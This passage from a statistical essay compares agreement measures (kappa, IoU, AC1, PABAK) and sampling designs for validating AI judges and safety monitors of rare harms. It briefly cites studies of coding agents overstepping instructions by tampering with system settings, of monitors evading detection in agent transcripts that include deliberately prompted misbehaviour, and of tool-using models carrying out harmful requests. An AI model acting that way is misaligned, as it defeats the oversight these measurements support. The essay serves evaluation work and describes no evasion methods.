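Some reasons researchers give for choosing one of these statistics over the other therefore matter little when harm is rare. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges of chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. The team expected mostly negative labels and chose kappa over F1 because it considered kappa robust to imbalance. The three judges' kappas against the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. If the failures had been very rare, F1 would have given nearly the same figures. Other teams reject kappa on the grounds that it collapses under imbalance, but that argument would also rule out F1 and IoU.

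Like IoU, Dice has a chance level that depends on how common the label is. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of many agreement statistics, suggests rescaling Dice to 2 × Dice − 1, because raters who neither agree nor disagree should score about 0.5. Random raters do score about 0.5 if each flags half the items, but if each flags only 1%, their expected Dice is 0.01. A Dice of 0.5 on a rare harm is therefore far above chance, yet the rescaling would turn it into 0.

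### IoU corrected for chance

The correction of IoU itself dates from the argument over Finley's tornado forecasts. Gilbert, one of Finley's critics, observed that anyone who issues enough warnings will get some right by luck. If R is the number of lucky hits, then

R = (outputs the judge flags × outputs the people flag) / all outputs.

Taking R away from the hits gives the Gilbert skill score:

(TP − R) / (TP − R + FP + FN).

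This is the formula for IoU with TP − R in place of TP. Kappa has the same relation to Dice, because its formula can be rearranged as

kappa = 2(TP − R) / [2(TP − R) + FP + FN].

IoU equals Dice / (2 − Dice) whatever the number of hits, so the same must hold after the subtraction:

Gilbert skill score = kappa / (2 − kappa).

Schaefer published this relation in 1990. It means that correcting IoU for chance gives kappa on another scale, so the corrected score ranks judges on a given validation set exactly as kappa does. Chance correction often turns a measure into some version of kappa, and *Chance-corrected measures for 2 × 2 tables that coincide with weighted kappa* (2011) gives a general form for such measures. Doolittle mentioned the formula for kappa in 1888, 72 years before Cohen, but dismissed it as having no scientific value, according to *Methodological and conceptual challenges in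 rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022).

The correction changes little when harm is rare, because R, the number of hits expected by chance, is the prevalence multiplied by the number of flags. At a prevalence of 1%, it removes one hit for every hundred flags. For the judge that flagged fifteen outputs in 1,000 and caught eight of the ten harmful ones, R is 0.15, so IoU falls from 0.471 to 0.466, and kappa is 0.636 compared with a Dice score of 0.640.

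The correction also cannot make scores comparable across prevalences, because it does not remove the false alarms. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 5% has a kappa of 0.85 when half of all outputs are harmful and 0.25 when 1% are. Its corrected IoU falls from 0.74 to 0.14.

### A forecaster who never predicts a tornado

Finley's 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado show how far the statistics can differ on real data. In August 1884 a correspondent signing as "G." wrote to *Science* that an ignoramus could be right 95% of the time by forecasting no tornado all season. On Finley's data, that strategy would have been right 98.2% of the time, more often than Finley was.

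| Statistic | Calculation for Finley | Finley | Never predicts a tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 2,708 / 2,803 | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| IoU | 28 / 123 | 0.228 | 0 |
| Gilbert skill score | (28 − 1.82) / (123 − 1.82) | 0.216 | 0 |
| Dice | 56 / 151 | 0.371 | 0 |
| Kappa | (0.96611 − 0.94743) / (1 − 0.94743) | 0.355 | 0 |
| Youden's J | 28/51 − 72/2,752 | 0.523 | 0 |
| PABAK | 2 × 0.96611 − 1 | 0.932 | 0.964 |
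| AC1 | (0.96611 − 0.05242) / (1 − 0.05242) | 0.964 | 0.981 |

Finley issued 100 tornado warnings over 2,803 occasions, and tornadoes occurred on 51 of those occasions, so chance alone would have given him 100 × 51 / 2,803, or 1.82 hits. He had about 15 times as many. IoU, kappa and J are all positive for Finley and zero for the forecaster who never predicts a tornado. Raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 are all higher for the forecaster who never predicts a tornado than for Finley.

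PABAK, or prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, is kappa with its chance agreement fixed at a half. This is the value for two raters who flip fair coins, and *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) explains that the adjustment assumes equally common labels and raters with the same flag rate. For a yes-or-no label,

PABAK = 2 × raw agreement − 1 = 1 − 2 × (FP + FN) / all outputs.

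So PABAK depends only on the number of mistakes. Finley made 95 and the other forecaster made 51, one for each tornado. A judge that flags nothing makes TP + FN mistakes, while a working judge makes FP + FN. PABAK therefore ranks any judge with more false alarms than hits (a precision below 50%) below one that flags nothing.

AC1 also has kappa's form, but with a different chance term:

AC1 = (raw agreement − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π)

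and π is the average of the two raters' flag rates. As flags become rare, π and γ both approach zero and AC1 approaches raw agreement. The chance term can't exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, so AC1 always lies between PABAK and raw agreement. The forecaster who never predicts a tornado gains twice under this formula, by making fewer mistakes and by lowering π, which reduces the deduction for chance.

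AC1 can score a useful judge below one that flags nothing. At a prevalence of 1%, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 5% makes 505 mistakes in 10,000 outputs and has an AC1 of 0.946. A judge that flags nothing makes 100 mistakes and has an AC1 of 0.990. An evaluator who chose between them on AC1 could therefore reject the judge that finds 90% of the harmful outputs. The judge that catches eight of ten harmful outputs with seven false alarms does score higher than one that flags nothing, but only by 0.991 to 0.990.

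### The dispute over AC1

Gwet argues that kappa exaggerates how often raters agree by chance. In his model, raters are sure about some cases and guess the rest by flipping a fair coin. Chance agreement, γ, is then half the probability that at least one rater guessed. Nobody can observe that probability, so Gwet estimates it as 4π(1 − π), where π is the share of cases raters flag. The estimate is 1 when raters flag half of all cases and 0 when they flag none.

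AC1 assumes that an unsure rater guesses as if tossing a fair coin, which is hard to accept for rare harms. A judge that can't tell harmful outputs from harmless ones has no reason to flag half of those it is unsure about, because it will usually be right if it labels everything harmless. Under Gwet's estimate, having almost no flags would count as evidence that the judge rarely guessed.

Gwet's main evidence against kappa is a calculation for two raters who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of cases at any prevalence. When half the cases are positive, kappa and AC1 are both 0.64. At a prevalence of 1%, kappa is 0.07 and AC1 is 0.78. Gwet considers it common sense that raters this accurate should get a high score, however rare the trait is.

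At 1% prevalence, each of these raters flags 10.8% of cases, and both flag only 1.8%. When one rater flags a case, the other agrees one time in six, and only one flag in twelve is correct. The kappa of 0.07 reflects the quality of those flags fairly well, while the AC1 of 0.78 mostly reflects the many cases that neither rater flagged.

Vach and Gerke (2023) defend kappa on similar grounds in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that γ is the probability that two independent raters with flag rate π would disagree. AC1 thus compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. It also reverses the effect of prevalence. For a fixed level of raw agreement, AC1 rises as one label becomes more dominant, although high agreement is then easier to reach by chance. When the raters' labels are unrelated, kappa is always 0, whereas AC1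 can be close to 1.

In one of their examples, two raters each call 90% of cases positive and disagree on 20%, the most those rates allow. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Swapping the positive and negative labels changes neither statistic, so a judge and a person who each flag 10% of outputs, but never the same ones, would get the same kappa and AC1, and their IoU would be 0.

Many papers make the problem worse by interpreting AC1 on a verbal scale that Landis and Koch drew up for kappa in 1977. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching page from the University of York, gives the scale, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". The raters in the bottom row of the first table had no flags in common, but their AC1 of 0.98 would count as "almost perfect" agreement. Vach and Gerke reject this use of the scale. So does *Some common statistical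 methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review that nevertheless lists AC1's lower sensitivity to prevalence as an advantage.

Researchers often cite a clinical study in favour of AC1, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013). Nine raters interviewed 67 patients to diagnose personality disorders, and AC1 was more stable than kappa and less affected by prevalence. The paper, which Gwet co-wrote, recommends AC1. The formulas predict this result, so it supports AC1 only if one already believes that the score should stay high when a diagnosis is rare. Vach and Gerke raise a similar objection to Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Gwet measured bias against a "true" value defined within his own model of guessing, so it is no surprise that AC1 came closer to it.

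For rare harms, Vach and Gerke's argument is more convincing, though a low kappa doesn't show that a judge is useless. The judge with a kappa of 0.25 at 1% prevalence still catches 90% of harmful outputs, and an output it flags is 15 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. It could work well as a first filter for human readers. Gwet is right that its accuracy on each class is the same as it was at 50% prevalence. Sensitivity and the false positive rate show this better than AC1, which would be even higher for a judge that flagged nothing.

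Some critics of kappa don't want AC1 either. Ebert and Milne object that kappa, like IoU, counts a missed disaster and a false warning equally. They also find its perfect score incoherent, because kappa assumes that the forecaster could have been right every time but calculates chance agreement from the number of warnings actually issued. One proposed repair divides kappa by the highest value that the two flag rates permit. A judge that made only one kind of mistake would then score 1, however many it made. Ebert and Milne reject this repair and recommend Youden's J, which also has problems.

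### Separate scores for harmful and harmless outputs

Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed a simpler remedy in a companion paper, also from 1990: report agreement on positives and agreement on negatives as two numbers. Positive agreement is Dice, and negative agreement is the same formula with the labels swapped:

negative agreement = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN).

Finley's positive agreement is 0.371 and his negative agreement is 0.983. The forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores 0 and 0.991 on the same measures. The two values show what each forecaster was good at more plainly than any single number in the table.

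Positive and negative agreement also show why raw agreement is so uninformative. Raw agreement is the average of the two, weighted by π and 1 − π respectively. For Finley, π is 2.7%, so his record on tornadoes contributes almost nothing to his 96.6% raw agreement. PABAK only rescales this average, so it has the same problem.

*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends separate agreement scores because a doctor who has made a diagnosis wants to know how likely a colleague is to make the same one. Positive agreement measures this directly. If one flag is picked at random from all the flags the two raters made, positive agreement is the probability that the other rater flagged the same case, whereas kappa can't be interpreted this way.

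When a harm is rare, negative agreement is close to 1 for almost any judge that doesn't flag too freely, so most of the information is in positive agreement. Positive agreement is the same as Dice, which converts exactly to IoU, so anyone who follows the advice already reports the equivalent of IoU. Negative agreement is still worth reporting because it keeps readers from mistaking a low Dice for disagreement on most outputs, which is the misunderstanding behind much of the literature on the paradox.

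### How papers of 2026 handle the paradox

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their instructions, and compares several judges with human labels. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, has a kappa of 0.85 for violations that involve reading files. Its kappa is −0.01 for tampering with system settings and −0.02 for exhausting resources, both of which are rare. The paper attributes these low values to the prevalence paradox, which it says mechanically lowers kappa despite high raw agreement.

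That explanation is too favorable to the judge. Kappa is negative only when the judge and the people share fewer flags than expected by chance. When violations are rare, the number expected by chance is less than one unless the sample is very large, so they almost certainly shared no flags, which would make IoU 0. Two raters who each flag 2% of cases, and never the same case, have a kappa of −0.02. There may have been too few violations to say much about the judge, but nothing suggests that it agreed well with the people on them despite the negative kappa.

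*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) rewrites prompts until a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, fails to do what they ask, and has three judges confirm each failure. Passes are the rare label, since failures make up 90–97% of verdicts. Any two judges agree 80–87% of the time, but their kappas run from −0.05 to −0.11. Khandelwal calls kappa unreliable for labels this skewed and would treat a value near zero as a sign of the skew, not as proof that the judges are independent.

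One judge passed one response and the other two passed three each. The published percentages fit the project's original 30 prompts, though the final version has 45. With 30 prompts, those agreement rates are possible only if no two judges passed the same response. The two more lenient judges each passed 10% of the responses, with none in common, which is a real example of the worst case described by Vach and Gerke. Their kappa is −0.11, and their AC1 would be 0.76. Their IoU would be 0.80 on failures and 0 on passes.

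Seven passes are too few to show that the judges can't recognise a good response. Khandelwal also acknowledges that the agreement comes mostly from failures being so common, and recommends reporting disagreement by type of task. It was 0% for reasoning, 13% for tool use and 33% for following instructions. This breakdown suits the project because it shows where a fourth model has to settle split verdicts. It wouldn't suit a judge of rare harm, because a category where harm almost never occurs will show little disagreement even if the judge misses every case.

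In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) report raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 for their human labels, but not kappa, on the ground that it collapses when one label dominates. They study judges that compare two answers and may declare a tie, and they found that telling a judge to ignore citations can make it call a tie when one answer is better. Two people labelled the test pairs so that the researchers could tell justified ties from unjustified ones.

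Their main claim rests on 100 pairs in which one answer had a moderate flaw. The two people agreed on all 100, and in 91 they both preferred the better answer. Kappa would therefore be exactly 1, so the skew would not have lowered it on the set that matters most. Another 100 pairs were meant to be too close to call. The two people disagreed on four of these and both preferred the same side in one, which gives an AC1 of 0.958 and a kappa of about 0.3. A third set had 200 pairs meant to be equivalent. Both people called 183 of them equivalent, disagreed on 16 and agreed on another label for one. AC1 is 0.918, while kappa would be about 0.1 at most.

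The omission does little harm to the paper's argument. Two people independently labelled 183 of 200 pairs equivalent, which is enough to show that the set consists mainly of equivalent pairs. The same labels would be nearly worthless for finding the few pairs that were *not* equivalent, and AC1 does not show this. The same is true of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects reports of AI harms from social media. Two people checked the system's work and judged most of it correct, and in some samples one of them gave the same verdict every time. Kappa was 0.000 in those samples, so the paper relies on AC1. Their verdicts are decent evidence that the system is mostly right, but they don't show that a rater who never objected could spot an error.

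AC1 is harder to justify when the rare cases matter most. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses it as the main measure of how well language models judge search results, because relevant documents are rare and kappa drops sharply as a result. But a search engine exists to find those rare documents, and a judge that called every document irrelevant would score well on AC1.

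Fixed thresholds have the same weakness. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal conversations, counts a PABAK of 0.70 or more as strong agreement between its judge and people. For a yes-or-no label, a PABAK of 0.70 means 85% raw agreement, which a judge that never flags anything will reach whenever positives make up 15% of the sample or less. The study accepts scores of 0.60 to 0.69 only if another chance-corrected measure supports them. AC1 is a weak safeguard here because it is never lower than PABAK on a yes-or-no label.

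Reporting several statistics together is safer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement and kappa. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1, except in a sample where kappa is undefined because every label is the same. When a harm is rare, readers can estimate IoU from kappa as kappa / (2 − kappa).

A paper that reports only PABAK can still be rescued if it says how often each side flagged. The share of outputs on which they disagreed is (1 − PABAK) / 2, and

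Dice = 1 − share in disagreement / (judge's flag rate + people's flag rate).

A PABAK of 0.96 means that the AI judge and the human labelers disagreed on 2% of outputs. If each flagged 2% of outputs as harmful, Dice is 0.5 and IoU is 0.33. If each flagged 1%, they had no flagged outputs in common, so Dice and IoU are both zero.

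## Choosing which outputs people label, and how many

The counts of hits, misses and false alarms behind an IoU score depend on which outputs people label. When harm is rare, evaluators often add extra harmful outputs to the sample to save labour. If they then score the judge as though the sample were ordinary traffic, they usually overstate how well it does.

### Random, enriched and flagged-only samples

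A random sample is the safest design, because any statistic calculated from it estimates the same statistic for all the outputs, but it requires many labels when harmful outputs are rare. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the number of random labels needed to estimate recall to a given accuracy is inversely proportional to prevalence. A thousand random outputs contain about ten positives at a prevalence of 1% and about one at 0.1%. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that random selection is still the usual way to choose items for testing a judge's reliability.

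The common alternative is to enrich the sample with positives. METR, which evaluates AI models, did this when it built MALT, a set of 10,919 AI agent transcripts for testing its monitors. Staff searched old runs for suspicious scores and telltale keywords, and also instructed models to misbehave. Of the 2,690 runs that people reviewed, 1,676 (62%) showed one of the behaviours of interest. METR warns that this share is not a meaningful base rate.

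An IoU calculated on such a set measures agreement on that set, not on real traffic. METR's best monitors caught 80–90% of true positives at a false positive rate of 5%. At that false positive rate, a monitor that caught 85% would have an IoU of 0.83 on a set with MALT's mix of reviewed runs, but only 0.14 on traffic with a prevalence of 1%. Weighting can't correct the 0.83, because nobody knows how likely each run was to end up in the set. The set can still provide estimates of sensitivity and the false positive rate if its cases resemble real ones, but METR has doubts about the resemblance because the prompted misbehaviour is often obvious.

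Other teams label only what the judge flagged. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight chatbot behaviours that may lead to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious. They ran the detectors on real conversations with signs of delusion and had people check every flag. For the best detector, a lightweight classifier followed by a language-model judge, 96.6% of flags were correct. Akpinar and colleagues say that these labels cannot give recall.

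Labeling only the outputs a judge flags still gives an upper limit on IoU. IoU can't exceed precision, because its denominator, the outputs flagged by either the judge or people, includes all the judge's flags. Here the limit is 0.966, but if the detector missed as many cases as it caught, its IoU would be 0.49. Checking the flags of several detectors, as this team did, reveals some of each detector's misses, but only those that another detector caught.

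*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which Claude may have disempowered its users, argues that when a behaviour is very rare, even a few confirmed positives give reasonable assurance of a low false positive rate. A classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many false alarms across a large dataset. A classifier could pass this check and still miss real cases.

*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to sort passages of platforms' terms and conditions into legal categories. Fewer than 4% of its possible labels were positive, so a random sample would have held too few positives to measure precision, and recall could not have been measured from a sample of only categorised passages. The team labelled 60 passages that the model had put in a category and 15 that it had not. Sampling from both groups is the right idea, but the scores then need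 to be weighted, and 15 uncategorised passages is a very small sample.

### Weighting each group to its true size

Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 100,000 outputs. People label 200 of the flagged outputs, chosen at random, and confirm 120 as harmful. They also label 800 of the 99,000 unflagged outputs and find 4 harmful ones. Statisticians call the flagged and unflagged groups strata.

| | Found in the sample | Each one stands for | Estimate for all 100,000 |
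|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and harmful (TP) | 120 | 5 | 600 |
| Flagged but harmless (FP) | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Unflagged but harmful (FN) | 4 | 123.75 | 495 |
| Unflagged and harmless (TN) | 796 | 123.75 | 98,505 |

Pooling the labels without weights gives an IoU of 120/204, or 0.59, and a recall of 120/124, or 0.97. With the weights, IoU is 600/1,495, or 0.40, and recall is 600/1,095, or 0.55, so the judge misses almost half of the harmful outputs.

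People read one in five flagged outputs but only about one in 124 unflagged outputs. A missed harm was therefore much less likely to enter the sample than a correct flag, but pooling the labels gives both the same weight. Precision is 0.60 with or without weighting, because correct and false flags both come from the flagged outputs, which were sampled at a single rate.

In general, each labelled output counts as one divided by its chance of being selected. If stratum h contains N_h outputs and people label n_h of them at random, the weight is N_h / n_h, and

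IoU = Σ (N_h / n_h) × both_h / Σ (N_h / n_h) × either_h,

where both_h is the number of labelled outputs in the stratum that the judge and the people both flagged, and either_h is the number that at least one of them flagged. The same weighted counts give Dice, kappa or any other statistic built on the four cells.

IoU for the full set of outputs has to be calculated by adding up the estimated intersection and union counts across strata before dividing. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, estimate an average human rating by weighting each stratum's mean by its share of all outputs. That works for an average but not for IoU. In the example, IoU is 0.60 among flagged outputs and 0 among unflagged ones, so weighting these scores by stratum size would give 0.006.

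When the strata are simply the judge's flagged and unflagged outputs, the formula shortens to

IoU = (F − FP) / (F + FN),

where F is the number of flags. The evaluator knows F exactly, so the labels only have to provide the number of false alarms and the number of misses.

The weights also work only if every output had some chance of being selected. If people never read outputs in Polish, or outputs that a keyword search missed, no weight can account for the harm in those outputs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest samples posts to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. The company favours posts with high risk scores but adds a small constant to each score, so that even the safest-looking post can be drawn.

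### What weighting changes in published results

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) reports counts very similar to those in the example. A small language model labelled 124,757 conversations from GitHub, a site where programmers discuss and share code, and marked 805 as toxic. A second program picked out 1,874 conversations where the model was likely to be wrong, and people relabelled those. To check the rest, people read 4,800 conversations that the model had labelled non-toxic and found that four were toxic. They also read 200 that it had labelled toxic and found that seven were not.

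The paper reports an F1 of 0.972 for toxic conversations, which matches the raw counts and corresponds to an IoU of 0.95. But the 4,800 conversations represented about 122,000, while the 200 represented about 780, so the four misses among the 4,800 represent about 102. Weighting each conversation by the number it represents lowers F1 to 0.92 and IoU to 0.85. Rahman and colleagues do weight the errors when they estimate that 129 wrong labels remain among the conversations nobody reviewed.

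Both versions leave out the 1,874 difficult conversations, where people found another 155 misses and 14 false alarms. Including those errors gives the language model an IoU of about 0.72 over the whole collection. The final dataset is more accurate because people corrected the errors they found. Without human review, the model's IoU would probably be closer to 0.72 than to 0.95.

Weighting can also make a judge look better. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had GPT-4o-mini decide whether chatbots had completed, partly completed or not completed what their users wanted. They checked it on 300 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with equal numbers from each of the judge's three labels. One annotator agreed with the judge on 52% of conversations and the other on 39%. After reweighting to the judge's actual mix of labels, they estimated agreement at 72% and 81%.

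The annotators agreed with most of the judge's "completed" labels but few of its "partly completed" ones. The first annotator agreed with 77% and 23% respectively, and the second with 95% and 16%. The published figures imply that the judge labelled roughly four fifths of all WildChat conversations "completed", so the weights moved the estimates towards the label on which the judge did best.

That improvement does not hold for the rarer label "not completed", which is the better comparison for a rare harm. The approximate scores below come from the confusion tables, with weights inferred from the published percentages.

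| | Agreement, unweighted | Agreement, weighted | IoU on "not completed", unweighted | IoU on "not completed", weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 52% | 72% | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Second annotator | 39% | 81% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Weighting raised the judge's agreement with both annotators but lowered its IoU with both. The annotator who agreed with the judge more often overall shared far fewer of its "not completed" labels than the other annotator did. Many of the disputed conversations contained little more than "Hi", so Hicke and Tomlinson decided to treat the judge's label with caution, as a sign of whether the user had a concrete task at all.

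Weighting raises IoU in some samples. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tests whether language models that can operate software tools carry out harmful requests. The judge flagged 95% of 16,822 responses as harmful, but only 45 of the 83 Portuguese responses that people checked. The judge and the human checker agreed on 38 of the 47 responses that at least one of them flagged, for an IoU of 0.81. Weighting raises it to about 0.86, mostly because the sample had far too many responses that the judge did not flag, which include all the harmful ones it missed. Harm is common in that test. When harm is rare, evaluators nearly always sample flagged outputs more heavily than unflagged ones, so pooling them without weighting overstates IoU.

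Readers can do these calculations if a paper reports how many outputs the judge flagged in total, how many outputs people labelled in each stratum, and what labels they gave. Without the totals, readers can't convert a score from an enriched sample into one for ordinary traffic.

### How precise a random sample is

The precision of IoU in a random sample depends on the size of the union, which is the number of outputs flagged by the AI judge, the human labelers, or both. The probability that an output in the union carries both flags is the true IoU, so for a union of a given size, the number of shared flags follows a binomial distribution. Chung and colleagues use this fact to test whether two species occur independently, but it also holds when the two sets of labels are related, as long as the outputs are drawn independently.

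Any standard interval for a proportion can then be used for IoU. The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small counts. If k of n flagged outputs carry both flags, it contains every value J for which

(k/n − J)² ≤ 1.96² × J(1 − J) / n.

With 5 shared flags in a union of 10, the estimated IoU is 0.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 0.76. For the judge that shared 8 flags with people in a union of 17, the IoU is 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.69. People labelled 1,000 outputs to get that result, but the 983 that neither they nor the judge flagged did not narrow the interval.

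An evaluator can calculate the sample size from the margin of error they want. At an IoU of 0.5, a margin of 0.1 with 95% confidence requires a union of 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1², or about 96 outputs. If the judge and the people each flag a share p of outputs, the union is 2p / (1 + J) of the sample, where J is the IoU. At a prevalence of 1%, the union is 1.33% of the sample, so people have to label about 7,200 random outputs. At 0.1%, they have to label about 72,000. Halving the margin to 0.05 quadruples both numbers.

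These numbers assume that outputs are nearly independent, which is often false for outputs from the same conversation. When the best detector built by Akpinar and colleagues found a behaviour in one response, it was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to find the same behaviour in the chatbot's next response. A hundred responses from ten conversations therefore provide much less information than a hundred from separate conversations. Zhang's coding sessions have a similar problem because one user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion. Evaluators can sample one response per conversation, or calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole conversations or users.

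### Why a few misses dominate the uncertainty

In the stratified example, the IoU of 0.40 is still very uncertain even though people labelled 1,000 outputs, because the estimate of 495 missed harms is based on four cases. One case more or fewer would change that estimate by 124.

An exact 95% binomial interval for 4 harmful outputs in 800 runs from 0.14% to 1.28%. It excludes rates that would produce four or fewer harmful outputs, or four or more, less than 2.5% of the time. Among 99,000 unflagged outputs, the interval corresponds to about 135 to 1,260 missed harms. With precision held at 0.60, IoU could be from 0.27 to 0.53, and recall from 0.32 to 0.82.

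The flagged stratum adds much less uncertainty to IoU. The interval for its precision is 0.53 to 0.67, so if the number of misses were known, IoU would range only from 0.35 to 0.45. Combining the worst ends of both intervals, and then the best ends, gives an IoU range of 0.23 to 0.59. This is wider than necessary because both estimates would have to be badly off at once to reach either end.

An approximate formula shows how the two sources of error combine:

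(standard error / IoU)² ≈ (1 − P) / (P × n₁) + [U / (F + M)]² × m(1 − m) / n₂.

P is precision. People labelled n₁ of the F flagged outputs and n₂ of the U unflagged ones. The share of unflagged outputs that are harmful is m, and the estimated number of misses is M. The two terms are 0.003 and 0.027, so the misses account for nearly nine tenths of the variance.

People would still have to label about 3,300 random outputs to estimate this judge's IoU as precisely as the 1,000 stratified labels do. For a margin of 0.1, they would need about 6,200 random labels or 1,900 stratified ones. Moving labels between the two groups would hardly help, since the example used 200 of its 1,000 labels on flagged outputs and the formula gives the smallest error at about 150.

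If people find no harm in the unflagged sample, the judge may still have missed harmful outputs, even though its recall appears perfect. If a fraction r of unflagged outputs is harmful, the probability of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when r is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three": after n labels without a positive, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

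If the 800 unflagged outputs had contained no harm, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.375%, or 371 harmful outputs among the 99,000. The estimated IoU would be 0.60, but the true value could be as low as 0.44, with a recall of 0.62. To be confident that the judge misses fewer than 100 harmful outputs, people would have to read about 2,970 unflagged outputs and find no harm. The rule is slightly too cautious for very small samples. If the 15 unflagged passages in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* had contained no misses, the miss rate could still have been as high as 18%, while the rule gives 20%. The team says those passages support little inference about recall.

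### Finding the misses with fewer labels

Most of the uncertainty comes from unflagged outputs, so the obvious way to reduce labelling is to guess which of them are harmful and have people read more of those. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) tested this in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, using 1.7 million online comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. Their "judge" was a list of ten keywords, which was about 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

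A separate classifier scored the comments that the keyword filter had passed, and the comments were divided by score into groups of equal size. People labelled a small pilot sample from every group, and most of the remaining labels then went to groups where toxic and harmless comments were mixed. The best version saved up to half of the labels that random sampling needed for the same precision, but the worst versions saved none. Using too many groups could waste labels, because each group needed its own pilot sample. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but cannot bias the result, because people still decide every label and weighting corrects for the uneven sampling.

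Even with a suspicion score, people still need to read some outputs that look safe. Suppose a classifier marks 5,000 of the 99,000 unflagged outputs in the example as suspicious. People label 300 of those and find 27 harmful, which suggests 450 misses. They label 500 of the other 94,000 and find none. The estimated IoU is now 0.41, but by the rule of three the safe-looking group could contain as many as 564 more harmful outputs, which would lower IoU to 0.30. The risk is greater if the suspicion score comes from the judge itself, because the harmful outputs that the judge confidently rates as safe will all be in the safe-looking group.

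Liu and colleagues found a related problem in human ratings of chatbot answers. Labeling more answers from groups that looked uncertain sometimes reduced the error, but it increased the error when people's ratings varied among answers with confident scores. They recommend starting with a simpler method, which is to group the outputs by score, label each group in proportion to its size, and combine the results with weights. Further correcting the estimate with the scores reduced the mean squared error by only about 1–5% in their main tests.

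Proportional sampling works poorly, however, for estimating the IoU of a rare harm. In the example, it would assign only ten of the 1,000 labels to flagged outputs, and the variance would be almost three times as large. Liu and colleagues were estimating averages for outcomes that were not rare, so a small group could not affect their estimates much. In the example, the flagged outputs are 1% of the traffic but contain all of the judge's true positives.

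Another common choice is to have people label equal numbers of outputs from each of the judge's labels. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) did this to check a judge of scientific answers, so that every level of its scores would be estimated about equally well. According to the paper, this also keeps the classes roughly balanced, which prevents one common class from dominating the agreement statistics. It's a sensible way to find out where a judge goes wrong. But a balanced sample has a different mix of outputs from real traffic, so its agreement needs the same weights as any other enriched sample before it can describe that traffic.

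Evaluators can also give each output its own chance of selection instead of forming groups. At Pinterest, a post's chance rises with its risk score and the number of times users saw it. Across three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone. In a simulation with the same number of labels, the method made the interval for prevalence about 46% narrower.

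Favouring high-risk posts too heavily made the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the risk scores to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores, because low-scoring posts had almost no chance of selection and any violation found among them received a very large weight. They recommend favouring high-scoring posts only as much as needed to find enough positives. They also use the same weighted sampling to choose the posts for checking their language-model labeller, so that its estimated error rates apply to what users actually see.

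Outputs can be divided into groups and also given individual chances of being labeled. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two to estimate the total error rate of classifiers that rarely make mistakes. On handwritten digits with an error rate of 1%, the combination cut the mean squared error to about a ninth of that from 100 random labels. On breast cancer data, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, and adding groups made it 1.65 times as efficient as random. On a second set of digits, sampling by score alone did better than the combination. These gains may not carry over in full to IoU, which requires separate estimates of false alarms and misses.

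A few methods estimate F1 directly, and their estimates can be converted to IoU. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which deals with rare image categories, builds on a formula for the most efficient sampling probabilities, but the formula requires the evaluator to know the F1 score already. Marchant and Rubinstein get around this by sampling in rounds. They start with a rough model of which items are positive, label a small batch, update the model and recalculate the probabilities for the next batch. Each label keeps the weight that applied when its item was drawn.

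The framework covers any smooth function of averages, including IoU, which is a ratio of two averages. Estimates of this ratio are slightly biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the number of labels grows. The method matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven tests, but it requires people to label in many small batches, which is awkward when experts are hired for a single session. For a one-off validation of a judge, a pilot sample followed by one larger stratified sample is probably good enough.

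## When the human labels are themselves wrong

The calculations so far treat the human labels as correct. But when harm is rare, even a careful annotator's false positives can outnumber the harmful outputs.

### One false flag in a hundred

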